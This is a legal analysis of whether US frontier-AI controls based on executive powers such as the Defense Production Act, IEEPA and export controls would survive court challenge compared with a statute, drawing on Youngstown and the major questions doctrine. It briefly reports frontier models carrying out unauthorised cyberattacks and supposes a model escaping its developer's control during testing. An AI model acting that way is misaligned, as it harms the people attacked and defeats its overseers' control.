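# Regulating Frontier AI by Executive Power or by Statute: Which Survives in Court, and Whether More Powerful Models Change the Answer

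## What separates a regime built on executive powers from one built on a statute?

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time, or close to it. Some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and advocacy groups, technical experts and even industry leaders have urged Congress to intervene. The United States government can try to control such models in two ways. In an executive regime, the President and his agencies use powers they already hold over exports, economic emergencies, defence production and government purchasing, most of which Congress granted decades ago for other problems. In a statutory regime, Congress passes a law for the purpose. As of early December 2026 it had not enacted such a law, so nearly everything Washington had done about frontier models was executive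 action or voluntary agreement.

The choice matters because companies can sue, and a company challenging an executive regime can argue that no law gave the government this power. That argument mostly disappears once Congress has legislated. The government's potential loss also depends on the court's remedy, because freeing one company from one order does far less damage than voiding a whole licensing system. "Legal challenge risk" therefore means the chance that somebody sues and wins, weighted by how much of the regime the remedy removes.

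### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

The Constitution is the highest law. It creates Congress, the presidency and the courts, and judges refuse to apply anything that conflicts with it. Statutes rank below it. They are bills that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress passes over his veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. A statute can bind companies directly. It can also give power to the President or an agency, which lawyers call a delegation, and delegations tend to come with conditions. Congress may, for instance, let the President act only after he has found an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and a required finding like this is called a statutory predicate.

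An agency rule has the force of law because Congress delegated the power to make it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) normally requires the agency to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice, and to repeat these steps to repeal the rule.

An executive order is a written instruction from the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives him a general power to issue one, though hardly anyone doubts that he has it. To have legal effect, each order must rest on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a delegation from Congress. The procedure for drafting orders comes from an executive order that President Kennedy signed in 1962. The budget office circulates a draft among agencies, and the Justice Department checks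 its legality before the President signs. Presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence.

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws shows how little an executive order can do alone. In it, Trump gave instructions to his own officials. The Attorney General was to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and try to withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them. Two advisers were to draft a bill, which has no effect unless Congress enacts it. The order does not override any state law and could not, as Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. The lawsuits and the withholding of grants each need a legal basis outside the order.

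An executive order can carry the same force as an agency rule where Congress delegated the power to the President personally, as it did in the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). But the President generally cannot use an order to cancel a rule that an agency made under its own statute.

Directives to a single company sit further down the legal hierarchy. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau can send a firm an "is informed" letter, notifying it that a particular action now requires a licence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, covers these letters among many other tools. The letter binds the firm only because a regulation provides for it, and the regulation is valid only because a statute supports it. A challenger can attack the letter, the regulation or the statute.

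An informal request has no legal force, so a company that refuses one breaks no law. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, for example, Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. A court has very little to strike down in a request, which makes requests the safest instrument in litigation, but probably the least dependable one when a company has strong reasons to refuse.

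### The steel seizure case

The leading case on what a President may do without a statute is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In late 1951, during the Korean War, steel companies and their workers could not agree on a new contract, and President Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board. The union accepted the board's report, but the companies rejected it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman signed an executive order directing his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents were to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

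The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. A district judge blocked the seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after Truman signed the seizure order.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorized the order. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it described the seizure procedure in one of them, the DPA, as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had considered giving the President power to seize plants in labour disputes and had voted it down. Black found no such power in the Constitution either,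 reasoning that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers even in wartime. He regarded Truman's order as legislating, because it set a policy of the President's own and prescribed how to carry it out.

Courts today rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson thought presidential power was not a fixed quantity and sorted it by what Congress had done:

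- Maximum authority: the President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. He then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and anyone who attacks the act carries a heavy burden of persuasion.
- The "zone of twilight": Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President must rely on his own constitutional powers, and the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
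- The "lowest ebb": the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He keeps only those powers that Congress cannot take from him.

Jackson considered presidential power to be at its "lowest ebb" in the steel seizure, because Congress had already passed laws on when the government may take over private property and Truman had used none of their procedures. Jackson's scheme gained recognition over time, and *The Untold Story of Robert H. Jackson's Youngstown Concurrence* (Magliocca, 2025) links its influence to Watergate, which led to a reassessment of executive authority.

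The government told the courts that even a brief interruption of steel production would endanger the nation. Black did not dispute this in his opinion, but treated it as irrelevant to who makes the law. Jackson went further, suspecting that a general emergency power "would tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that Congress could grant emergency powers in advance and had often done so. In 1939 the Attorney General counted 99 separate statutory grants of emergency or wartime power. Modern emergency statutes work the same way, in that their powers become available only when a President declares that the statutory conditions are met.

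Still, *Youngstown* is weaker authority against the argument that danger expands presidential power than its result suggests. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, wrote that where Congress has prescribed no procedure, the President's power depends on the gravity of the situation. Justice Harold Burton, also in the majority, left open what a President could do if an invasion were imminent. The three dissenters relied heavily on world conditions in 1952. So four of the nine justices would have given the size of the threat some weight, at least where Congress was silent, and a fifth reserved the question.

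The government also usually starts from a stronger position in a dispute over AI than it did in the steel case. Truman's lawyers disclaimed reliance on any statute, whereas a President who acts on frontier AI can usually cite one and so claim maximum authority. The dispute is then over whether the statute covers what he did. If a judge decides that it does not, the President may be in a worse position than if Congress had said nothing. Clark's example was *Little v. Barreme*, an early case in which Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing *to* French ports, but the President's instructions led to the seizure of a ship sailing *from* one. The Court held the seizure unlawful because Congress, by granting the narrower power, had excluded the wider one.

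### Four ways to attack an executive act

Challengers can make four kinds of argument. The first is that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the government's action. The second is that officials followed the wrong procedure, for example by skipping public comment or omitting a finding that Congress required. The third is that the decision was unreasonable ("arbitrary and capricious" in legal terms) because the agency ignored important evidence or gave an incoherent explanation. The fourth is that the action violated a right, such as free speech or due process.

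Challengers usually raise all of these through APA review. A person or company harmed by an agency's final decision asks a federal court to set it aside, and the judge examines the reasons and the record the agency had when it decided, ignoring justifications its lawyers think of afterwards. The Supreme Court has held that courts cannot review the President's actions directly under the APA, as Richards explained, so challengers sue the officials who carry out his orders. The steel case likewise named Sawyer as the defendant, although that suit did not rest on the APA. Purely procedural attacks on executive orders have not succeeded. Congress can also exempt a programme from APA review, and it has largely done so for export controls, which leaves challengers with constitutional claims and the narrower claim that an official acted *ultra vires*, or beyond any power the law gives.

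Against an act of Congress most of this falls away.

| Argument | Against an executive act | Against an act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Open: the government must point to a statute or the Constitution | Narrow: Congress needs only one of its constitutional powers, and its power over interstate commerce is very broad |
| Wrong procedure | Open against agencies, unless Congress exempted them | Closed in practice: Congress owes nobody a comment period or a finding of fact |
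| Unreasonable decision | Open against agencies, with the same exception | Closed as a separate claim: judges weigh the reasons for a law only when testing it against a constitutional right or limit |
| Violated right | Open | Open |

The protection in the right-hand column covers only what Congress itself wrote into the law. If Congress sets up an AI agency and leaves the details to it, all of that agency's rules belong in the middle column. Two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission raised this problem in Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023). Courts require clear authorisation from Congress for executive decisions of vast economic or political significance, they noted, but clear text is hard to pass because legislators often need ambiguity to collect enough votes. The officials had seen this happen with the Telecommunications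 Act of 1996.

### Why governments use old powers anyway

The obvious reason to rely on executive powers is speed, since a President can sign an order in an afternoon. LawAI concluded, in short, that existing powers could not support a full system for tracking AI hardware and licensing the creation and release of frontier models. But the legislation such a system needs could be months or years away, and until it passes the government has only its existing powers.

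Congress has been slow to legislate on AI. In mid-September 2026 senators had introduced or were preparing a "kill switch" bill, a bill to ban superintelligence and a general safety bill, with no timetable for a vote on any of them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's opposition to regulation was one obstacle to consensus. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects openings for bipartisan bills but calls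 the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Another attraction of executive powers is secrecy. Congress debates most bills in public, while an agency can write to a single company or withhold a programme's details. By 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department was requiring AI developers to report safety-test results, but it had not published further details or a proposed rule when LawAI wrote its memo.

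But executive action is easy to undo. A later President can revoke an order with a signature, as Trump did in January 2025 with Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that led to those reports.

### Federal action on frontier AI, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which uses the DPA to make developers report on their most capable models.
- December 2025: President Trump, back in office, directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws.
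- June 2026: Trump asks developers for time to assess models before release, and the government issues an export-control order on models made by Anthropic, a leading AI company.
- September 2026: the White House announces an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*; the accord is voluntary.
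- 3 December 2026: officials and signatories set dates under the accord, including external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

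## Which existing powers could be used on frontier AI, and how well do they fit?

The main candidates are the DPA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and Executive Order 13873, which covers foreign technology in American supply chains. The DPA applies to companies that operate entirely within the United States, but it mostly lets the government place orders, pay for production and collect information. The other three let the government prohibit activities, but only those involving a foreign country, company or person. None of the four clearly lets the government forbid an American company to train a model or sell it to Americans, a power that a licensing system would need.

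### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA early in the Korean War so that the government could get what it needed from private industry. Congress let four of the act's seven original titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The expired powers included requisitioning property, and Truman's lawyers had called the procedure for that cumbersome in the steel case. The surviving titles let the President put defence orders first (Title I), subsidise production (Title III) and, among other things, collect information (Title VII).

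These powers serve the "national defense", a term that Congress has widened several times. In 1950 it meant military and atomic energy work (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). It now also covers homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems so vital that their loss would cripple the economy or public health. A President would have little trouble arguing that a model able to attack power grids concerns national defense, but it is less clear whether the DPA lets him do anything about the model.

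Section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President two powers. He may require a company to accept contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform them ahead of its other work. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose, on conditions he sets. Neither power requires a declared emergency. But before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would cause real hardship in that market.

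A priority order could make an AI developer or cloud company serve the government before its other customers. In February 2026, officials threatened to go further. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its contract, and officials warned that they might invoke the DPA, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. Still, demanding more of a company's product fits the DPA's purpose better than demanding that the company stop.

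Section 705 of the DPA lets the President obtain information, require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect property "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". His requests must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of industry's capacity to support the national defence. Before each inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but individuals also risk up to a year in prison and a court can order compliance.

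The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, has mostly used section 705 to survey defence-related industries. When LawAI wrote its memo in July 2024, the bureau had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

Most of the DPA is temporary. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Anyone relying on a priority order after that date first has to check that Congress renewed the act. Section 705's text keeps it in force for two years after a lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a renewal bill would narrow Title I so that the President could invoke it only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August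 the Senate had no companion bill.

### Powers that depend on a foreign connection

IEEPA lets the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. Congress passed it in 1977 to limit the emergency economic powers that Presidents had been using in peacetime, and Presidents have since used it mainly for sanctions. To use it, the President must declare an emergency about a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must be unusual and extraordinary, and its source must be wholly or substantially abroad.

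The President declares the emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. He has to name the statutes he intends to use, and the emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. These requirements have not been much of an obstacle. LawAI counted 71 emergencies under the 1976 act, and IEEPA was the only or main statute in 65 of them.

IEEPA's requirement of a foreign source is harder to meet for frontier AI. A Chinese group that uses an American model for hacking fits the text well, but an American model that escapes its developer's control during a test in California does not, because both the threat and the developer are domestic. The president could use IEEPA to make an American developer run safety evaluations before it sells subscriptions abroad, as LawAI suggested, or to make a foreign developer meet security standards before it sells in the United States. The act exempts "informational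 materials", and it is unclear whether a court would treat model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves) as exempt.

Executive Order 13873 draws its authority from IEEPA, so it adds less than a separate power would. Trump signed it in May 2019, amid worries about Chinese telecoms equipment. It lets the Commerce Department block, or set conditions on, deals in information and communications technology from suppliers under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". Commerce must first decide that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The department could try to use the order to keep a Chinese model off the American market. The order affects an American developer only if the developer buys or uses adversary technology.

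The President can use ECRA without declaring an emergency. It directs the President to control exports of goods, software and technology under American jurisdiction for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Commerce Department does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose control list covers more than 3,000 kinds of item. Exporting a listed item may require a licence, depending on where it is going and who will use it.

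These rules define "export" broadly. Posting non-public data on the internet can count, and so can showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A developer with foreign engineers might therefore need licences for its own staff. Another rule requires Americans to get a licence to "support" certain foreign weapons or military intelligence work, even if they export nothing themselves.

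The Commerce Department can also act fast. After it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia designed modified versions that complied. The department banned those a year later and waived the usual 30-day wait before the new rule took effect.

But the EAR generally exempt software and data that a developer has published without restriction, so a company can fall outside the rules by releasing its model weights to everyone, while a company that keeps its weights secret is covered. The exemption makes sense for a law meant to keep secrets from foreign rivals, since publication ends the secrecy. It is backwards for a safety regulator, because nobody can recall published weights.

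### From reporting to licensing

The table rates each power by how far it would let the government regulate an American company that develops frontier models. The ratings are judgments about legal fit, and no court has ruled on most of these uses.

| Power | Reporting of training runs | Mandatory testing | Temporary halt to one model | Licensing of all frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA survey power (section 705) | Good: the text covers reports and records, at home as well as abroad | Weak: officials may inspect property, but the text does not mention ordering new tests | None: it only gathers information | None: a company that has reported needs no permission to go ahead |
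| DPA priority orders and allocation (section 101) | Weak: reports could only be a term of a government order or allocation | Weak: the government could order tests as a service, but a developer may object that it does not sell them | Weak: the government can put other work first but cannot plainly forbid work | Weak: rationing chips to approved companies would imitate a licence without a clear basis |
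| IEEPA | Partial: it can cover foreign customers' training runs but hardly a domestic developer's own | Partial: tests can be a condition of foreign sales | Partial: it can stop foreign dealings, unless the exemption for information applies | Weak: purely domestic training and sales involve no foreign party |
| ECRA and the EAR | Partial: officials can ask for details when a company needs an export licence | Partial: tests can be a licence condition, but only for exports | Partial: a new licence requirement can stop exports quickly, but not domestic use as such | Weak: licences are the normal tool, but domestic release is not an export and published models are mostly exempt |
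| Executive Order 13873 | Weak: it covers only deals with adversary suppliers | Weak: conditions can attach only to those deals | None for an American model: the supplier is not under an adversary's control | None: nearly all American models fall outside it |

Reporting fits best because section 705 requires no foreign element and a company has to provide only information. Testing is a harder fit because a power to require reports covers the results of tests a company has already run, but doesn't plainly cover an order to run new ones. The government's best reply would be that section 705 also allows inspection of "property", which could let government experts examine a model.

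A halt raises a different problem because the government has to forbid something. Under Title I, it could order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, a possibility LawAI mentioned when discussing licensing. The developer would argue that officials placed the order only to stop the model. Commerce regulations also let companies reject priority orders for goods or services they do not supply. LawAI thought the President could override those regulations by executive order, though it cited a scholar who considers the point unclear.

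Export controls are more useful here than for testing, so the fit does not worsen steadily along every row. The Commerce Department can send a letter to a single company barring it from sending model weights abroad without a licence. It is less clear whether letting a foreign customer use the model over the internet counts as an export.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 probably comes closest to a power to shut down frontier AI. In a war or national emergency, it lets the President close certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, which computers do. The device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and Congress presumably did not have data centres in mind. LawAI thought it an unlikely tool and doubted that courts would accept its use.

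Licensing every frontier model would mean forbidding each one until the government approved it, including models that never leave the country. The most direct workaround is for the government to ration AI chips, allocating them only to companies that meet its safety conditions. To control the civilian chip market this way, the President would first have to find that chips were scarce and that defence needs required the controls. He would then be using a power meant for sharing out scarce supplies to decide which companies were safe. Even for sharing out supplies, the government has rarely used this allocation power since the end of the Cold War. One exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country during COVID-19.

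The government could also regulate frontier AI partly through its purchasing. The President can set conditions for federal contracts if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement, and LawAI expected AI safety conditions to pass that test. Separate procurement statutes let agencies exclude suppliers as security risks. In either case, a developer that can do without federal business can avoid the rules.

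### Executive Order 14110

Only the Biden administration has used the DPA to impose a general duty on frontier developers, and it chose a reporting duty, the kind the DPA fits best. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were essentially large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

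Companies had an "ongoing" duty to report on training and how they protected it, on who held the model weights and how the weights were secured, and on the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. But section 4.2 did not require companies to wait for approval before training or releasing a model.

The order invoked the DPA without naming a provision, but its wording closely followed section 705, and in January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the scheme as a survey. The department proposed a formal rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it.

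Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists argued, in different versions, that the DPA is about production and does not authorize oversight. Mehra set out the argument in detail. Section 705 allows the President to collect information for administering the DPA, which exists to ensure the country has the goods it needs for defence, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation, which is not the DPA's purpose. She also pointed out that the order referred to fraud, bias and lost jobs, none of which has much to do with defence.

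LawAI defended the order based on the statute's text. It argued that section 705 does not require an emergency and at most requires the information to be relevant to national defence, which Congress defined broadly. LawAI also rejected the distinction between production and safety, because testing is part of making any sophisticated product. In 2018 the bureau had used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17 military aircraft, and its report devoted more than ten pages to physical and cyber security spending.

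The defenders have the better argument about what the government could ask. The aims that Mehra found hardest to connect with defence came from the order's general statements of purpose and policy, while section 4.2 itself covered matters such as stolen weights and dangerous capabilities. She also accepted that a President could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order addressed specific foreign threats and was tied to concrete defence needs. So the dispute was partly about how Biden justified the duty, and a better-drafted order might have met much of her objection.

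The critics had a stronger argument about duration. Earlier surveys had collected information about an industry at one point in time, whereas this duty had no end date. A court could have upheld a single survey and still rejected permanent supervision. LawAI itself called the peacetime use of section 705 aggressive and unusual, and noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to peacetime data collection under the section as an intrusion on American businesses.

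No court appears to have decided whether the DPA can support the reporting duty. Nobody had sued over the duty by July 2024, and Mehra was still discussing judicial review as a future possibility in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order. So neither the year in which companies reported nor the revocation is evidence either way.

### What has changed since LawAI's 2024 memo

LawAI had ruled out a full oversight system but expected the government to keep using some of its existing powers. It rated further use of export controls as likely and of the DPA as reasonably likely. It did not estimate how lawsuits would turn out, because that would depend too much on how the government used each power.

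The reporting scheme that the memo described as "already in use" ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. LawAI considered the most aggressive uses of Title I unlikely because recent administrations had been reluctant to use the full power, but the February 2026 threat against Anthropic makes that reluctance harder to assume. More ordinary uses of the DPA continue. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to address bottlenecks in munitions production through voluntary agreements with industry, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

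LawAI suggested using the same voluntary-agreement power for AI. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that cooperate under an agreement the President has approved get a defence against antitrust suits, so competing developers could share safety information or agree to slow the growth of training runs. The section has no expiry date, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But it cannot bind a developer that declines to join.

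The use of export controls has changed most. In 2024 the government applied them mainly to AI hardware, and LawAI treated controls on the models themselves as largely theoretical. In June 2026, an order applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

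## When must Congress have spoken clearly?

When the government cites an old statute to justify a new control on AI, a court has to decide whether the statute authorizes it. Normally the judge looks for the best reading of the text. But when officials claim a power of vast economic or political significance, the Supreme Court has required them to show that Congress clearly granted it. This requirement, called the major questions doctrine, is a threat to an executive regime for frontier AI.

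### How the doctrine works

Judges begin by asking whether the claimed power is extraordinary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the power's "history and breadth" or its "economic and political significance" has to give them "reason to hesitate" before they conclude that Congress meant to grant it. Four features point that way:

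- Economic size: recent cases involved sums ranging from billions of dollars in compliance costs to $430 billion in cancelled debt.
- Political significance: the decision is one that legislators would expect to make themselves.
- Novelty: nobody has used the statute this way before.
- An old statute: officials claim to have found the new power in a law that has been in force for many years.

The Court has never set a dollar threshold or said how many of these features a challenger must show, so the parties can dispute whether the doctrine applies before they reach the statute. Showing that the economic stakes are large gets easier as frontier models become more important to the economy.

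If the government claims an extraordinary power, it must point to "clear congressional authorization". A reading that the dictionary allows isn't enough, because judges also look at the rest of the statute, how Congress normally grants that kind of power, and whether the Constitution gives the power to Congress. Until 2024, courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which is nearly the opposite approach.

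Broad words can still be enough in some settings. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), long before the doctrine took its present form, the Court let the President charge licence fees on imported oil under a law that allowed him to take whatever action he considered necessary to "adjust" imports threatening national security. A neighbouring provision of that law mentioned import duties.

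The government lost four prominent cases under the doctrine between 2021 and 2023. Three of them concerned responses to COVID-19.

- *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021): a public health law allowed regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to stop evictions. The Court did not question that this would slow the virus. It still refused to read a disease-control law as a power over landlords and tenants nationwide.
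- *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022): the federal workplace safety agency relied on its power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" to impose a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. The Court held that those words did not stretch so far.
- *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022): the Environmental Protection Agency could set pollution limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court acknowledged that closing coal plants would reduce emissions, but held that the phrase did not let the agency force the whole country away from coal.
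- *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023): a statute let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" student-loan rules during a national emergency. The government argued that an emergency law exists to give officials room to respond to the unforeseen. The Court rejected this and struck down the plan to cancel $430 billion of debt.

Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor dissented in all four cases. They thought Congress had used broad words because it wanted officials to have broad powers.

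### The tariff case

The closest precedent for a dispute over AI is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026. The case concerned IEEPA, the emergency statute that a President would probably use first to control foreign dealings in AI models.

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and cited IEEPA to impose tariffs in response to both. One set of tariffs taxed imports from all trading partners at a rate of at least 10%. He changed the rates often, and at one point most Chinese goods faced a total tariff of 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued. The government conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it had to show that IEEPA authorized them.

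The government's case rested on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart. The Court held, six to three, that they do not grant the power to impose tariffs.

Chief Justice John Roberts set out an ordinary reading of the text, on which all six justices in the majority agreed. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things the President may do, such as investigate, block and prohibit, but it doesn't mention tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates securities trading but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

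The government replied that a tariff is milder than a ban, and that IEEPA plainly allows bans. The Court thought the power to tax was a different kind of power, however mild the tax.

Roberts then relied on the major questions doctrine in a part of his opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. The government had said that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and could support trade deals worth $15 trillion, far more than was at stake in the student-loan case. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's nearly 50 years. When Congress had knowingly delegated tariff powers, it had used words such as "duty" and set strict limits, including maximum rates, time limits or required investigations. Under the government's reading of IEEPA, a President could avoid all of these limits by declaring an emergency, which the government claimed courts could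 not review.

Kagan, Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because the ordinary reading already decided the case. Jackson also consulted the committee reports on IEEPA and concluded that Congress had meant to let the President freeze and control foreign property.

In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that a tariff is a normal way to control imports. An appeals court had held in 1975 that the same words in IEEPA's predecessor allowed some tariffs, and the Supreme Court decided *Algonquin* a year later. Kavanaugh thought the authorization was clear enough because anyone reading IEEPA when Congress passed it in 1977 would have understood it to cover tariffs. He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to a foreign-affairs statute.

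Trump used section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to replace many of the tariffs almost at once. As the Congressional Research Service explained, this law expressly allows an import surcharge, but only up to 15% and for 150 days, and only to deal with certain international payments problems. Government lawyers had earlier told a court that the section had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The switch gave the President clear authorization for tariffs but subjected him to a statutory condition that he might not be able to meet. A President who moved an AI rule from IEEPA to a narrower law could face the same trade-off.

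### What is binding

Only the parts of Roberts's opinion that a majority joined are binding precedent. The table separates them from the rest.

| Proposition | Support in the tariff case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA's power to "regulate ... importation" does not include tariffs | Six justices | Binding |
| Tariffs are taxes, and IEEPA gives no power to raise revenue | Six justices | Binding, as reasoning behind the result |
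| The major questions doctrine applies to tariffs under IEEPA | Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett | Not binding |
| Emergency statutes are not exempt from the doctrine | Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett | Not binding here, but a majority rejected a nearly identical argument for an exemption in *Biden v. Nebraska* |
| Foreign-affairs statutes are not exempt, at least for tariffs | Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett | Not binding |
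| The doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs | Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, in dissent | Not binding |
| What else "regulate ... importation" covers | The Court expressly left this open | Undecided |

The major questions doctrine is still law, because majorities adopted it in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska* and lower courts have to follow them. But the officials in the four earlier cases were agency heads and a cabinet secretary, and no majority has yet applied the doctrine to a power that Congress gave the President personally, as Congress did in IEEPA.

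### Is there an exception for foreign affairs?

Kavanaugh had already suggested this exception in his concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about the charges that fund subsidised telephone and internet services. The main issue was how much power Congress may delegate, even when it does so clearly. The Court kept its longstanding, lenient test, under which a delegation is valid if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who receives the power. But it noted that Congress must give more guidance when the official's actions will affect the entire national economy.

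The ruling makes it hard to attack a clear AI statute by arguing that Congress delegated too much power. A challenger to an executive regime usually has a better chance of showing that Congress never delegated the power.

In his concurrence, Kavanaugh wrote that the President has some foreign-affairs powers of his own, and that Congress often means to give him wide discretion in foreign affairs and national security. If so, judges who require extra clarity in such laws will misread them. Thomas and Alito joined Kavanaugh in the tariff case, so three justices now support an exception for these laws.

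Roberts accepted that Congress may intend to give a President wide authority in foreign affairs. But he saw no reason to presume that Congress meant to hand over the power to impose tariffs, which the Constitution gives to Congress alone in peacetime. He also rejected the idea that judges should read a statute broadly because it deals with grave problems, writing that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". His answer to Kavanaugh covered only tariffs and left the question open for other foreign-affairs powers. Michael Dreeben, a former Deputy Solicitor General, one of the officials who argue for the government in the Supreme Court, thought this left room for the conservative justices to agree again in a national security case (*Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, 2026).

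Whether Congress must have spoken clearly may depend largely on what power the President would have without the statute. He had none over tariffs. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, drew this test from Gorsuch's opinion and applied it to export controls. He concluded that the President has no power of his own to stop a private company from selling civilian technology abroad, but that military technology is a harder case because the President commands the armed forces. Frontier models are hard to classify because the same model can do office work and find weaknesses in military software.

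Kavanaugh objected that sorting cases this way would be "jurisprudentially chaotic", since lawyers do not agree on which powers the President holds independently. The criticism is fair and would apply with some force to AI. But his exception has a similar problem, because a judge has to decide when a rule is about foreign affairs.

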